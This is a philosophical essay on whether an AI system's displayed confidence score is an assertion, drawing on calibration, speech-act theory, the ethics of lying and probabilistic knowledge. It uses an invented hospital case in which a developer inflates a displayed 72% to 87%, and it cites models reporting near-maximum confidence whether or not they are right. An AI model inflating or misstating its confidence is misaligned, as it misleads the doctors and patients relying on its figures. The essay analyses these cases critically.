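# Is a numeric AI confidence score an assertion?

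## Confidence scores, assertion and why the difference matters

A confidence score is the number that an AI system, or the interface around it, shows beside an output to indicate how likely the output is to be right. A program that reads chest X-rays may print "Pneumonia 87%" next to the film, and one that reads invoices may attach 0.95 to the total it extracts. A doctor who says "I'm 87% sure this is pneumonia" has made an assertion, which means presenting something as true. Colleagues may ask for the grounds, object that it is wrong or, if the doctor believed nothing of the kind, call it a lie. It is much less clear whether anyone asserts anything when the program displays its number. The number might be more like a thermometer reading, which can be wrong or rigged but cannot be a lie.

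### How a score reaches the screen

A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, first computes a raw number of any size for each label. A function called softmax then turns these numbers into fractions that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a model that labels chest X-rays computes 0.94 for "pneumonia" and 0 for "no pneumonia". Since e to the power 0.94 is about 2.56, and e to the power 0 is 1, pneumonia gets 2.56 out of 3.56, or 72%. Softmax is the usual source of what Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, call the classifier's confidence in a label. It guarantees that the results have the form of probabilities, but not that 72% of X-rays with this score show pneumonia.

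Commercial products add further steps to the calculation. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* describes how one chest X-ray tool, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, calculates its score. For each kind of lesion, a neural network produces a coarse map of the film with a probability at each point. The software then takes the highest value on the map as the score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Developers may then change the number before anyone sees it. Often they recalibrate it by comparing scores on past cases with the known answers and fitting a correction. They may also adjust it for its effect on the reader. The underlying estimate is the number the system computed before anyone adjusted it for display.

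People also choose what the interface shows. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* describes a hospital where Lunit's software has processed every chest X-ray since March 2020. Doctors scroll to a second image that labels each lesion with an abbreviation and a percentage, and the software outlines a lesion only above 15%. Another product, AI-Rad Companion, scores findings from 1 to 10, and according to *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, the manufacturer has preset it to hide everything scored 5 or below. When it shows no findings, the model may have found nothing or may have scored every finding 5 or below.

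### Calibration and credence

A system is calibrated if, at every score, the score matches the share of cases it gets right. For example, of every 100 chest X-rays that it scores at 80% for pneumonia, 80 show pneumonia. In symbols, P(right | score = s) = s.

A score can be calibrated without being useful. Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. A score is calibrated if it equals the average probability of the label within the case's group. If all patients are in a single group, a system that gives everyone 10% is calibrated as long as 10% of them have pneumonia, even though its scores don't help identify which patients have it. If the groups are as fine as the data allow, a calibrated score is the true probability given everything the system can observe. Machine-learning researchers usually work between these extremes and group cases by the score itself,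 as in the example of the films.

An AI's confidence score can differ widely from how often it is right. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Usefulness of Artificial Intelligence-based Chest X-Ray Screening*, followed 363 patients at three public health facilities in Chhattisgarh, India, whom an X-ray program had flagged for tuberculosis. Their "AI probability score" averaged 0.91. Doctors confirmed tuberculosis in 44.63% of them, and in 54.59% of those who scored between 0.91 and 1.00. The rate among flagged patients was 22.22% at one facility and 86.67% at another. Part of the gap may come from the difference between signs on an X-ray and confirmed disease, but anyone who read 0.91 as a 91 in 100 chance of tuberculosis would have greatly overestimated the confirmed rate. The scores did carry information, since confirmed patients averaged 0.94 and the others 0.88.

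Some developers say their scores should not be read as frequencies. *Confidence Scores*, part of the documentation for scio, a software library that computes such numbers, says that only the order of the scores matters and that the developers deliberately ignore the scale. LandingAI gives its customers a score between 0 and 1 for each piece of text its software extracts from a document, and warns them that it is "not a probability of correctness". Microsoft sells a similar service with a similar-looking score, but its *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* says that the score "indicates probability". Readers therefore cannot tell from the number alone whether it is meant as a probability.

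Credence, by contrast, is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. A doctor whose credence in pneumonia is 0.72 is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from a bag in which 72 of the 100 balls are red. Someone can hold a credence about a single patient, whereas checking whether scores are calibrated takes many cases. Only something that has beliefs can have credences. A printed table of past frequencies can be well calibrated without believing anything, so calibrated scores alone do not establish that a model has credences.

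### A hospital system that shows 87% for 72%

The following case is invented. A hospital uses a system that reads chest X-rays, and for a certain patient its underlying estimate of pneumonia is 72%. The estimate is calibrated: of the films that get 72%, 72 in 100 show pneumonia. The developer has noticed that doctors give the system too little weight, and has the interface show 87% instead. A simple rule will do it. Add 1 to the raw number before softmax, so that 0.94 becomes 1.94, and 72% becomes 87%. The figure reaches people in three forms:

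1. The bare label. "Pneumonia 87%" appears beside the film.
2. The chatbot's sentence. A doctor asks the system's chat assistant about the film, and the reply is "I am 87% confident this is pneumonia."
3. The developer's published claim. The product documentation states that 87 in 100 cases so labelled have pneumonia.

The bare label closely resembles some scores already in use. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* describes Lunit's tool as giving each of ten possible findings a score between 0 and 100. The published claim resembles Microsoft's statement in *Custom models* that a confidence of 0.95 means the prediction is likely correct 19 times out of 20.

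The developer's motive is also plausible. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its numbers did not improve their diagnoses on average, partly because they gave those numbers too little weight. Another reason was that they treated the AI's number and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same film, and inflating the number would not correct that mistake.

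The adjustment itself has a precedent, in the laboratory. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked members of the public to judge such things as which city a photograph showed or whether a comment was sarcastic. Participants marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw a piece of advice on the same scale, and could then move their own mark. The advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, standing in for an AI, and was roughly calibrated. From the responses the researchers built a model of how people take advice, and used it to search for the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers. They looked among rules of the form

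displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α|A| + β)),

where A is the logarithm of the odds behind the original advice. With α = 1 and β = 0 the advice stays as it was. With α = 1 and β = 1 the formula is the invented developer's rule. The best rule they found made the advice more confident than its record warranted, and it worked: in a follow-up with British participants on two of the tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the inflated advice than with the original. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test clinicians, and they used tasks on which the advice was generally better than the people receiving it. They also concede that an AI adjusted in this way can mislead its users, and they do not consider the method fit for practical use.

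### Speech acts and assertion

A speech act is something a person does in saying something, such as asking, promising, warning or asserting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case. An utterance is an assertion, and not a question or a guess, because it has assertoric force, a notion that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. Force is separate from content. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is. Since the same words can occur with or without assertoric force, the presence of "Pneumonia 87%" on a screen doesn't settle whether it is an assertion.

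Grammar does not settle whether a confidence score is an assertion. The bare label has no verb, but the philosopher Robert Stainton has pointed out that people often assert things with fragments, as when someone looks at a car and says "very fast". The chatbot's reply is a full sentence in the first person, but Donald Davidson argued that no form of words can guarantee an assertion, because actors and jokers can use the same words without asserting anything.

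The effect on the reader does not make a confidence score an assertion either. J. L. Austin, who founded the theory of speech acts, distinguished what a speaker does in speaking, such as warning someone, from the effect of doing it, such as frightening them. A doctor who sees a score of 87% and orders antibiotics has come to believe something because of the number, but doctors also come to believe things because of a rash, which is not an assertion.

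Saying that a score "presents" pneumonia as likely does not show that the score is an assertion, because "presents" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, an out-of-date label on a bottle still presents the contents as cough syrup, though nobody now vouches for it. In the strong sense, somebody means the label to apply. Only the strong sense would make the score an assertion, but that sense already includes assertoric force, so using it here assumes the conclusion.

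Most philosophical accounts of assertoric force that bear on scores belong to three families. Some philosophers define assertion as the speech act subject to a particular norm, for instance that one should assert only what one knows. Others say that to assert something is to express a belief in it, or to represent oneself as having that belief. A third group says that it is to take on a commitment, so that the speaker accepts blame if the claim proves false and must defend or retract it if challenged. When a doctor talks to a colleague, it seldom matters which account is right, because the doctor normally has the belief, falls under the norm and answers for the claim. It could matter for a machine's score, because a company might answer for a score that expresses nobody's belief.

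### Lying with a number

Most people would object to the invented developer's adjustment, but what they should object to depends on whether anyone has asserted 87%, because that may determine whether anyone has lied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition is that to lie is to make a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Many philosophers now hold that a lie must also be an assertion. For example, Yin has no girlfriend but wants his friend Bolin to think he has one. When Bolin asks, Yin sarcastically replies, "Yeah, right, I have a girlfriend", hoping Bolin will think the sarcasm is hiding a real relationship. Yin has lied under the traditional definition but not under the stricter one, because he did not assert that he has a girlfriend.

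Recent work mostly favours the stricter requirement. Under it, if showing the bare label "Pneumonia 87%" asserts nothing, then showing it when the underlying estimate is 72% is not a lie, whatever the developer intended. It may still deceive. People can deceive without lying by faking a limp or putting on a police uniform, and also by saying something true. Marsili and Löhr's *Saying, commitment, and the lying–misleading distinction* discusses a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him in good health yesterday but knows that he has since been killed. Telling her "He's fine" would be a lie, while telling her only that he was fine yesterday would be misleading but not a lie.

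The traditional definition of lying does not settle whether the developer lied. It requires a statement made in conventional signs, and a word with a percentage beside it could well qualify. But it also requires an intention that the hearer believe the false statement, and this developer may have no such intention. If doctors habitually discount what the system shows, the developer may display 87% so that they end up near 72%, which the developer believes to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying discusses speakers who do this to listeners who distrust them, and on the traditional definition they are not liars. Several of the assertion-based definitions drop the intention to deceive. On those, a developer who asserts 87% while believing 72% has lied, even if the aim was to help doctors reach the right figure, so the verdict depends on whether displaying the score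 was an assertion.

The published claim is the easier case. A company states in its documentation that 87 in 100 cases with that label have pneumonia, but the true figure is 72. If the people who wrote the sentence knew that, they lied to their customers. The chatbot's sentence is harder because, although it has the form of a doctor's sincere report, the developer chose the figure, the software produced the words, and it is not obvious whom "I" refers to.

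## What the number could be saying

An assertion needs content that the speaker presents as true. The developer's published claim has such content, namely that 87 in 100 cases with this label have pneumonia. The bare label "Pneumonia 87%" doesn't specify what the figure is a percentage of, and people disagree about this even with familiar percentages. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a survey in which researchers asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. Several thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. Meteorologists normally mean that when conditions are like today's, rain follows in 3 cases out of 10.

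### The diagnosis and the number

A classifier usually produces the word and the number in separate steps. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) describes how most text classifiers work, and the invented hospital's system can work the same way. A model spreads probability over the possible labels, and then a rule picks one, normally the most probable. If the model gives pneumonia 40%, bronchitis 35% and healthy lungs 25%, the screen will show "Pneumonia 40%", even though that diagnosis is more likely wrong than right by the system's own figures.

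A display might therefore assert that this patient has pneumonia, or it might assert that pneumonia is 87% likely. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the first assertion was false, but the second may still have been correct, because a likelihood of 87% is consistent with some patients being healthy. The distinction matters for the invented developer, who changed only the number. The rule picks pneumonia at both 72% and 87%, so if the display asserts only the diagnosis, the adjustment did not make its assertion false.

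Asserting both a flat diagnosis and a confidence score below 100% would be odd, because adding the score seems to take back the diagnosis. Moss (2015), in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, takes up an observation by the philosopher Seth Yalcin about detectives discussing a masked murderer. A detective can sensibly say "It is not John" or "It might be John", but not both together. "The patient has pneumonia, and there is a 13% chance that the patient doesn't" is odd in the same way.

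Very high scores may be an exception, because people speak loosely. Easwaran (2018), in *Probabilistic Knowledge*, a review of Moss's later book of that name, compares flat statements of belief to saying that a meeting starts at 3:00. Such a statement is acceptable if the truth is close enough for the purpose at hand. "Pneumonia 99%" might therefore be acceptable as a flat diagnosis, but "Pneumonia 40%" could not be, and 87% is doubtful when the treatment carries risks. So for most scores, the number is the better candidate for what is asserted, and it could mean several things.

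### A place in an order

At a minimum, "87%" could be a rank. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a score relative if it is meant to rank correct predictions above incorrect ones, and absolute if it is meant to match how often the model is right. The scio developers deliberately ignore scale. They give 2.78 as an example of a score and allow infinite ones. They ask only for consistency, meaning that anyone who trusts a prediction with a certain score should also trust every prediction that scores as high or higher.

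Read this way, "87%" means that the pneumonia label deserves more trust than labels with lower scores and less than labels with higher ones. A person could assert that, and it would be false if, over many films, labels at 80% were right more often than labels at 87%.

The hypothetical developer's rule adds 1 to the raw number, which raises every pneumonia score but keeps the films in the same order. If the scores are only ranks, the new 87% means the same as the old 72%. But the developer raised the score to make doctors give it more weight, and that works only on doctors who read the score as more than a rank, which the percent sign encourages them to do.

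Some scores are percentages of something but not probabilities. A random forest is a program made up of many decision trees, each of which votes for a label, and its confidence is the fraction of trees that chose the winner. If 87 of 100 trees vote for pneumonia, "87%" is an accurate count of the votes. Some of the pedestrians thought meteorologists' percentages were counts of this kind. *MACEst* (2021) classes such numbers as heuristics for ordering predictions, not true probabilities. The trees learned from overlapping data, so they can agree far more often than they are right.

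### A frequency among similar cases

On the frequency reading, the score asserts its own calibration:

P(correct | score = s) = s.

A score of 0.87 could mean that 87% of all labels with that score are correct. Anyone can assert this claim, and it is true or false like any other statistic. Because a system may rarely give exactly the same score twice, researchers usually test the claim by grouping scores into bins. For example, they might compare the average score of all labels scored between 0.85 and 0.90 with the share of those labels that were correct.

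Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, drops the requirement that the scores be equal and calls predictions calibrated on a set of cases if they add up to the number of events that occur. Scores of 0.95, 0.87, 0.60 and 0.58 add up to 3, so they are calibrated if three of those four patients have pneumonia, whichever three they are.

One patient cannot settle whether 87% is right, because having pneumonia and not having it are both possible whether the rate for such films is 87% or 72%. Kyburg and Teng (2013) argue more generally, in *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability*, that whether a single statement proves true or false "cannot confirm or refute" the probability someone gave it. They go a little too far when they add that the outcome is no evidence about the probability. If the true rate is 72%, 28 in 100 such patients should be free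 of pneumonia, compared with 13 in 100 if it is 87%. One patient without pneumonia is therefore slight evidence for the lower figure, though not enough to refute the higher one.

If the 87% is right, then out of a hundred patients given that score, usually about 80 to 94 will have pneumonia. A count of 72 would be very hard to explain by chance. But Kyburg and Teng point out that the link between a probability and a long-run frequency is itself only probable.

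A frequency describes a class, but a doctor wants to know about a particular patient. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. Dawid traces the figure to the website of a testing company, Myriad Genetics, which gave it as the upper limit of the risk, by age 70, for people with a faulty BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene. On a strict frequency reading, Jolie was wrong to take it as her own risk because, as Kyburg and Teng note, probability then no longer applies to the single case.

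The answer also depends on which class the case is placed in. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. The share of his other exams that Karl has failed and the share of other students who fail statistics give two different, reasonable-looking estimates of his risk of failing. The same problem arises with the tuberculosis patients in Chhattisgarh. The share with confirmed disease differed so widely between facilities that one facility's rate would badly mislead a doctor at another.

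Höltgen nevertheless answers that Jolie was right, with the qualification that 87% was her risk according to a method that used her gene. In Höltgen's view, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which computes a number from selected features of a case. A method that used other features could have given Jolie a different number, and neither number would be a property of her that doctors had discovered. If so, "87%" is incomplete until the reader knows the method. It could still be an assertion, just as "It's raining" is one even though listeners have to supply the place.

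### The support that the evidence gives

"87% likely" might instead be about this one patient. It could mean that the film supports pneumonia to degree 0.87. Philosophers such as Rudolf Carnap treated probability this way, as a relation between evidence and a statement, something like partial entailment. The number could hardly mean a physical chance, because the patient already has pneumonia or does not, so that chance is 1 or 0.

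On this reading, the number is true if the evidence supports pneumonia to exactly that degree, whatever the patient turns out to have. A person can assert the number without knowing any frequency. But it is hard to find out whether the number is true, since Dawid sees no routine way to compute such values.

Dawid offers something close to a test of whether a probability is correct. Suppose a weather forecaster's figures match the frequency of rain over all days, and also over every subset of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Dawid proved that if two forecasters with the same information both pass every such test, their forecasts must get ever closer as the days accumulate. In the long run, the information determines the correct number, so a figure such as "87%" can be right or wrong. But nothing guarantees that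 any forecaster can pass, and the correct values are usually not computable, so the theorem doesn't give a hospital a practical way to check the figure.

A degree of support also leaves out how much evidence lies behind it. In one of Moss's examples, Eric has checked the colour of his son Liem's shirt on 800 days, and it was green on 500. Liem's friend Madeleine has checked on 8 days, and it was green on 5. Each has a credence of 0.625 that Liem is wearing green, but only Eric can comfortably say that Liem is "definitely likely" to be wearing green. Similarly, "Pneumonia 87%" looks the same whether the system learned from thousands of similar X-rays or from a handful.

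### A report of the system's own confidence

The chatbot's sentence "I am 87% confident this is pneumonia" has the form of a report about the speaker. Read that way, it is true if the system's credence in pneumonia is 0.87 and false otherwise, whether or not the patient has pneumonia and however accurate the system has been in the past. Even if AI systems have credences, someone would still have to specify which of a language model's numbers is the credence.

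*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two. To get one, the researchers ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct and read off the figure it writes. To get the other, they ask whether the answer is correct and look at how probable the model makes the words "True" and "False" as its reply:

confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

If "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.20, the confidence is 0.60 divided by 0.80, or 0.75. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) instead describes multiplying the probabilities of the successive pieces of text that make up the answer. Three pieces at 0.9 each give about 0.73.

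These figures need not agree. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. The same paper cites Miao and Ungar's finding that a model's internal signals of calibration and of stated confidence lie in unrelated directions. A chatbot's "87%" could therefore match one internal number and be far from another.

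Reading the number as a report of the speaker's own confidence is awkward even for people. If a doctor says "It's 87% likely to be pneumonia" and a colleague replies "No, that's an old scar", the colleague is disputing the diagnosis, not a report about the doctor's mind. Moss quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett on a speaker who utters a conditional. She does not assure her listener that her own probability is high, but "is assuring me of that high value". There is even less reason to read a bare label as a report of this kind, since it contains no "I".

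### A content that describes no fact

Moss herself proposes that sentences about what is likely do not describe anything. On this view, to believe that snow is likely is simply to have a high credence in snow. In *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, MacFarlane (2019) explains that, for Moss, such a belief is not about an objective probability, a frequency, the bearing of some body of evidence, or anyone's credence.

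Philosophers often represent the content of an ordinary assertion as a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. "The patient has pneumonia" corresponds to the worlds in which the patient has it, and anyone who accepts the assertion rules out the rest. Moss's proposal replaces the worlds with probability functions. A probability function, written μ, assigns every statement a number from 0 to 1, following the laws of probability. It is like a full record of how confident someone might be about everything.

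Let p be the statement that the patient has pneumonia. The content of "It is 87% likely that p" is then

{μ : μ(p) = 0.87},

the set of all probability functions that give p the value 0.87. They can differ about everything else. One may give a broken rib 0.10 and another 0.60, and both belong to the set. "Probably p" corresponds to a larger set, in which μ(p) is above 0.5, and plain "p" to the functions that give p the value 1.

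When a single function represents a doctor's credences, the doctor believes the content if that function belongs to the set. Believing that pneumonia is 87% likely is therefore just having a credence of 0.87 in it. This requires no opinion about past films or the doctor's own mind.

A speaker who asserts the content proposes that the listener's credences have this property too. Greco, in *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, explains the effect through common ground, which is what the people in a conversation take for granted. Suppose two doctors have agreed that pneumonia is more likely than not. Credence functions that give it 0.6, 0.72 or 0.87 all fit what they have agreed. If one doctor says "It's 87% likely" and the other accepts this, only the functions that give it exactly 0.87 still fit.

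An older approach puts the number in the attitude. The content is just that the patient has pneumonia, and 0.87 measures how strongly somebody believes it. For the bare label, somebody would need to have that belief. Moss's approach puts the number inside the content, where a speaker can assert it. Easwaran presents Moss's choice as one between a single attitude to complex contents and many attitudes to simple ones.

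Moss's main argument concerns people who overhear such remarks. Eric says that Liem is probably wearing green, judging by the shirts Liem has worn before. An eavesdropper who has just seen Liem in red can reply that this is false. If Eric was describing his own evidence, the reply makes no sense, because he described it correctly. If he was describing everyone's evidence, including the eavesdropper's, he had no grounds for saying it. Both the remark and the reply make sense if Eric was recommending a credence, which the eavesdropper has reason to reject.

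On Moss's deflationary view, as Greco reports it, "87%" can be called true even if it describes nothing, because to call it true that pneumonia is 87% likely is only to repeat that it is 87% likely. A doctor with a credence of 0.87 will therefore call the display true, and a doctor with a credence of 0.30 will call it false. Once a laboratory has settled the diagnosis, everyone who knows the result will call the display false, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. MacFarlane prefers to say that such contents are true or false relative to a state of information, which would make "87%" true relative to the film and false relative to the laboratory result. This disagreement matters for whether people can know probabilistic contents, as Moss (2018) argues they can.

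*On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, an unfinished critique of the book, accepts that such remarks describe no fact and concludes that they are not assertions. In an example adapted from Moss, a criminal in Paris says it is unlikely that James Bond is in London, and an eavesdropper in London replies, "No it's not." That reply sounds fine, but it would sound wrong if the criminal had said "It's .1 likely". The eavesdropper could instead say "That's inaccurate" if Bond is certainly in London. The critique infers that a number makes the remark a forecast, which can be more or less accurate but not true or false. Making a forecast would be more like a jury delivering a verdict than making an assertion. Someone can agree that the jury found for the plaintiff and still disagree with the verdict.

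The example doesn't fully support the conclusion drawn from it. "No it's not, it's more like .9" is a good reply to "It's .1 likely", so people do contradict explicit numbers, as long as they offer another number. The critique is right, though, that a score can be bad without being false. The critique measures a forecast's inaccuracy as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A display of 87% has an inaccuracy of 0.20 if the patient has pneumonia and 2.94 if not. For 72%, the figures are 0.47 and 1.84. If 72 in 100 such patients have pneumonia, the average inaccuracy per patient is 0.97 for the inflated score and 0.86 for the original, so the adjustment makes the forecasts worse even if no forecast is an assertion.

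If Moss is right, we can't deny that a display asserts "87%" just because there is no fact for it to describe. But a set of functions is only a content, and someone still has to assert it.

### What the makers say their scores mean

Product documentation shows that makers mean very different things by their scores. Ansys' guide *Confidence Score* covers software that predicts engineering simulation results from a design's shape. The software estimates how uncertain its prediction is, partly from how far the new design lies from those it trained on, and places that uncertainty on a scale set by the training data. A score of 1 corresponds to the uncertainty level that 5% of the training examples fall below, and 0.66 to the level that 95% fall below. A score of 0.87 therefore means that the prediction's uncertainty is about two-fifths of the way from the 5% level to the 95% level. That is a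 definite claim that could be false, but it compares the prediction's uncertainty with the training data and doesn't give the chance that the prediction is right. Ansys tells customers that the score is neither a statistical probability nor a direct measure of the size of the error.

Inventive AI's software drafts answers from a customer's documents and rates each one High, Medium or Low. According to the company's *What is a Confidence Score?*, every answer starts at High and can only move down. The software deducts for missing citations, personal information, a negative tone or vague phrases such as "it depends". A correct answer that includes someone's personal details can therefore drop to Medium. The rating records the result of an inspection, so it is false if the software missed a fault or found one that wasn't there.

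Microsoft presents its scores as frequencies, while scio's developers vouch only for the order of theirs. The invented hospital's developer published a claim like Microsoft's. If that claim determines what "Pneumonia 87%" on the screen means, the score is false, because the true figure is 72%. If the developer had published scio's rule instead, the same 87% would give only the film's rank, which the adjustment would not have changed.

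## Knowledge and truth as tests of a stated probability

Even if "Pneumonia 87%" has one of these contents, showing it may not assert that content. Many philosophers would decide whether it does by asking what rule governs the display. The best-known candidate is Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, which says that one should assert something only if one knows it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Williamson thinks this rule makes assertion what it is, as the rules of chess make chess what it is. On this view, asserting something without knowing it is like giving an order without the authority to do so.

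### The evidence for the knowledge norm

G. E. Moore noticed that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could easily be true of someone. The knowledge norm explains the absurdity, because it requires a speaker to know both halves of the sentence to assert it properly. To know the first half, the speaker must know that dogs bark. But nobody can know something false, so if the speaker knows the second half, they don't know that dogs bark.

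Suppose someone holds a ticket in a large, fair lottery and hasn't heard the result. It seems wrong to tell them flatly "Your ticket did not win" based on the odds alone, however many tickets there are. Defenders of the norm explain this by saying that the odds don't let anyone know that the ticket lost.

"How do you know?" is a fair reply to most assertions, and someone who asks it assumes that the speaker does know. The speaker can't avoid the question by answering "I never said I knew".

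The lottery example counts against reading "Pneumonia 87%" as a flat diagnosis. With 2,000 tickets, a given ticket has a 99.95% chance of losing. If that is too low to justify saying "You lost", then 87% is too low to justify saying "You have pneumonia". But a friend who knows how many tickets there are can properly say "Your ticket has a 1 in 2,000 chance". Likewise, the 87% can be properly stated even if the diagnosis can't, provided that somebody knows the number is right.

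Moore's observation supports the same conclusion. A doctor can say "It's 87% likely to be pneumonia, but I don't know that it is", but it would be odd to say "It's 87% likely, but I don't know that it's 87% likely". The oddity may disappear when the score appears on a screen. A bathroom scale can carry a sticker warning that it may read two kilos high without its readings seeming absurd. If doctors would find a similar notice beside an AI's score just as normal, they are not treating the score quite as they treat a colleague's remark.

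A developer can answer "How do you know?" about a published claim by producing a validation study. The hypothetical developer who claims that 87 in 100 such cases have pneumonia, when the true figure is 72, has no good answer. That claim breaks the knowledge norm because nobody can know something false. A doctor can ask the same question about the bare label, but has to ask the developer.

The evidence for the knowledge norm is weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the argument from "How do you know?" the least compelling, because a speaker can meet the challenge by giving good reasons. "Are you sure?" is also just as natural a challenge, and by the same reasoning it would show that assertion requires certainty. Some assertions also seem proper without knowledge. Someone who reads 4:35 off a stopped clock when it happens to be 4:35 doesn't know the time, but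 does nothing wrong in telling it. Jennifer Lackey describes Stella, a teacher who believes in creationism but tells her pupils that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, because she recognises that the evidence favours it. Stella doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, yet it seems the right thing for her to say.

Stella matters here because an AI system may have no beliefs. A system without beliefs would break Williamson's rule with every score, however accurate, if the rule applies to it at all. Lackey's rule requires only that it be reasonable to believe what one asserts. Under Manuel García-Carpintero's rule, one should assert something only if doing so puts one's hearers in a position to know it. A score could meet that requirement even if the system itself knew nothing.

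### Can anyone know that pneumonia is 87% likely?

If the score states a frequency, people can know it as they know other statistics. On the view in Moss (2018), the belief is just a credence of 0.87, and what people would know is less clear. Moss argues that such a credence can itself be knowledge, just as a full belief can. For example, someone's 0.4 credence that it is raining can be knowledge.

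The idea explains some things that justified credence does not. In a case MacFarlane retells, the organisers of a rodeo know that 60% of the audience climbed the fence to avoid paying. They are justified in a credence of 0.6 that Elwood, a member of the audience, climbed it. Civil courts require only that a claim be more likely than not, yet it seems the organisers can't sue Elwood on that basis. Moss's explanation is that they don't know that Elwood is 60% likely to have climbed the fence, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistic.

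A calibrated score could fall short of knowledge in the same way. Suppose that across all hospitals, 72 in 100 films scored at 72% show pneumonia, but this film comes from a clinic where pneumonia is rare. The doctor's credence of 0.72 may be reasonable, but it isn't knowledge. Or suppose a fault makes the screen show 72% for every film, and 72% happens to be right for this one. The doctor has the right credence by luck, like the person who trusted the stopped clock.

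### A coin that has already landed

MacFarlane's first worry is that knowledge has to be true. Someone has checked that a coin is fair and flipped it, but hasn't looked. If anyone ever knows a probability, this person knows that the coin is 50% likely to have landed heads. But there is a short argument that it is not:

1. Either the coin landed heads or it landed tails.
2. If it landed tails, it is not 50% likely to have landed heads.
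3. If it landed heads, it is not 50% likely to have landed heads either, because it certainly did.
4. So it is not 50% likely to have landed heads.

The same argument would work against 87%, since the patient either has pneumonia or does not.

Moss replies that the conclusion doesn't follow. On Moss's account, step 1 means that it is certain that the coin landed heads or tails, or C(heads or tails). The argument requires the stronger claim that heads is certain or tails is certain, which is C(heads) or C(tails). The person who hasn't looked is certain that one of the two happened but is not certain of either.

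MacFarlane accepts this reply. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* tries to avoid it by arguing without the word "or". The paper derives the conclusion by assuming one outcome, then derives it again by assuming the other. Moss could answer that assuming heads, in this setting, means assuming that heads is certain, so the two cases leave out everyone who hasn't looked. The paper describes that answer as unattractive, but it seems no worse than the one MacFarlane accepts. Both depend on the difference between a coin landing heads and someone being certain that it did.

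MacFarlane says a difficulty remains when the person looks at the coin. They will then know either that it certainly landed heads or that it certainly landed tails, and either way they will know that heads is not 50% likely. But they can't know now that heads is 50% likely and later know that it is not, because only true things can be known. So anyone who claims to know that heads is 50% likely has to predict that looking at the coin will give them a false belief. Once they have looked, they will say instead that they never knew. Likewise, a doctor who knew that pneumonia was 72% likely would have to expect the laboratory test to give everyone a false belief, which is absurd, since the doctor orders the test to find out more.

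MacFarlane avoids this because, on his relative view of truth, the later belief is false given what the person knows before looking and true given what they know afterwards. Moss rejects relative truth but can still say that the later belief will be justified. MacFarlane doubts that it will be, because a justified belief is one formed in a way that can be expected to lead to true beliefs, and looking leads to beliefs that are false given what the person knows beforehand.

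In *Probabilistic Truth, Relativism, and Objective Chance*, Schimmelpfennig (2023) agrees that Moss's treatment of truth works formally, but argues that it would leave knowledge of probabilities rare and unstable at best. Schimmelpfennig proposes a relative notion of truth based on objective chances. For an X-ray, the patient's condition is already settled, so much would depend on what the chances are relative to.

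This dispute affects what a laboratory result implies about an earlier score. On MacFarlane's view, a doctor could have known that pneumonia was 72% likely relative to the film, and the result doesn't change that. If truth is not relative, anyone who learns the result has to conclude that nobody ever knew pneumonia was 72% likely.

### Being right by luck

Knowledge also excludes luck, as the stopped clock shows. Philosophers often express this as a condition called safety, which a belief meets if there is no close possible world where the person holds it and it is false. But on Moss's view a probability doesn't describe a fact about a world, so it isn't obvious how one could be false there. Moss answers that "It is 60% likely that Jones smokes" is true at a world if that world is 60% likely to be one where Jones smokes.

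However the coin landed, it could easily have landed tails. In a world where it landed tails, it certainly didn't land heads, so "heads is 50% likely" is false there and the belief isn't safe. Moss replies that how likely something is depends on how one describes it. Suppose ticket 23433 won a lottery last night and the presenters nicknamed it "Winner". It may be very unlikely that ticket 23433 won, but not at all unlikely that Winner did. In the same way, a world described as "the world where the coin landed tails" has no chance of being a heads world, but the same world described as "the world where the coin was flipped a bit harder" has a 50% chance.

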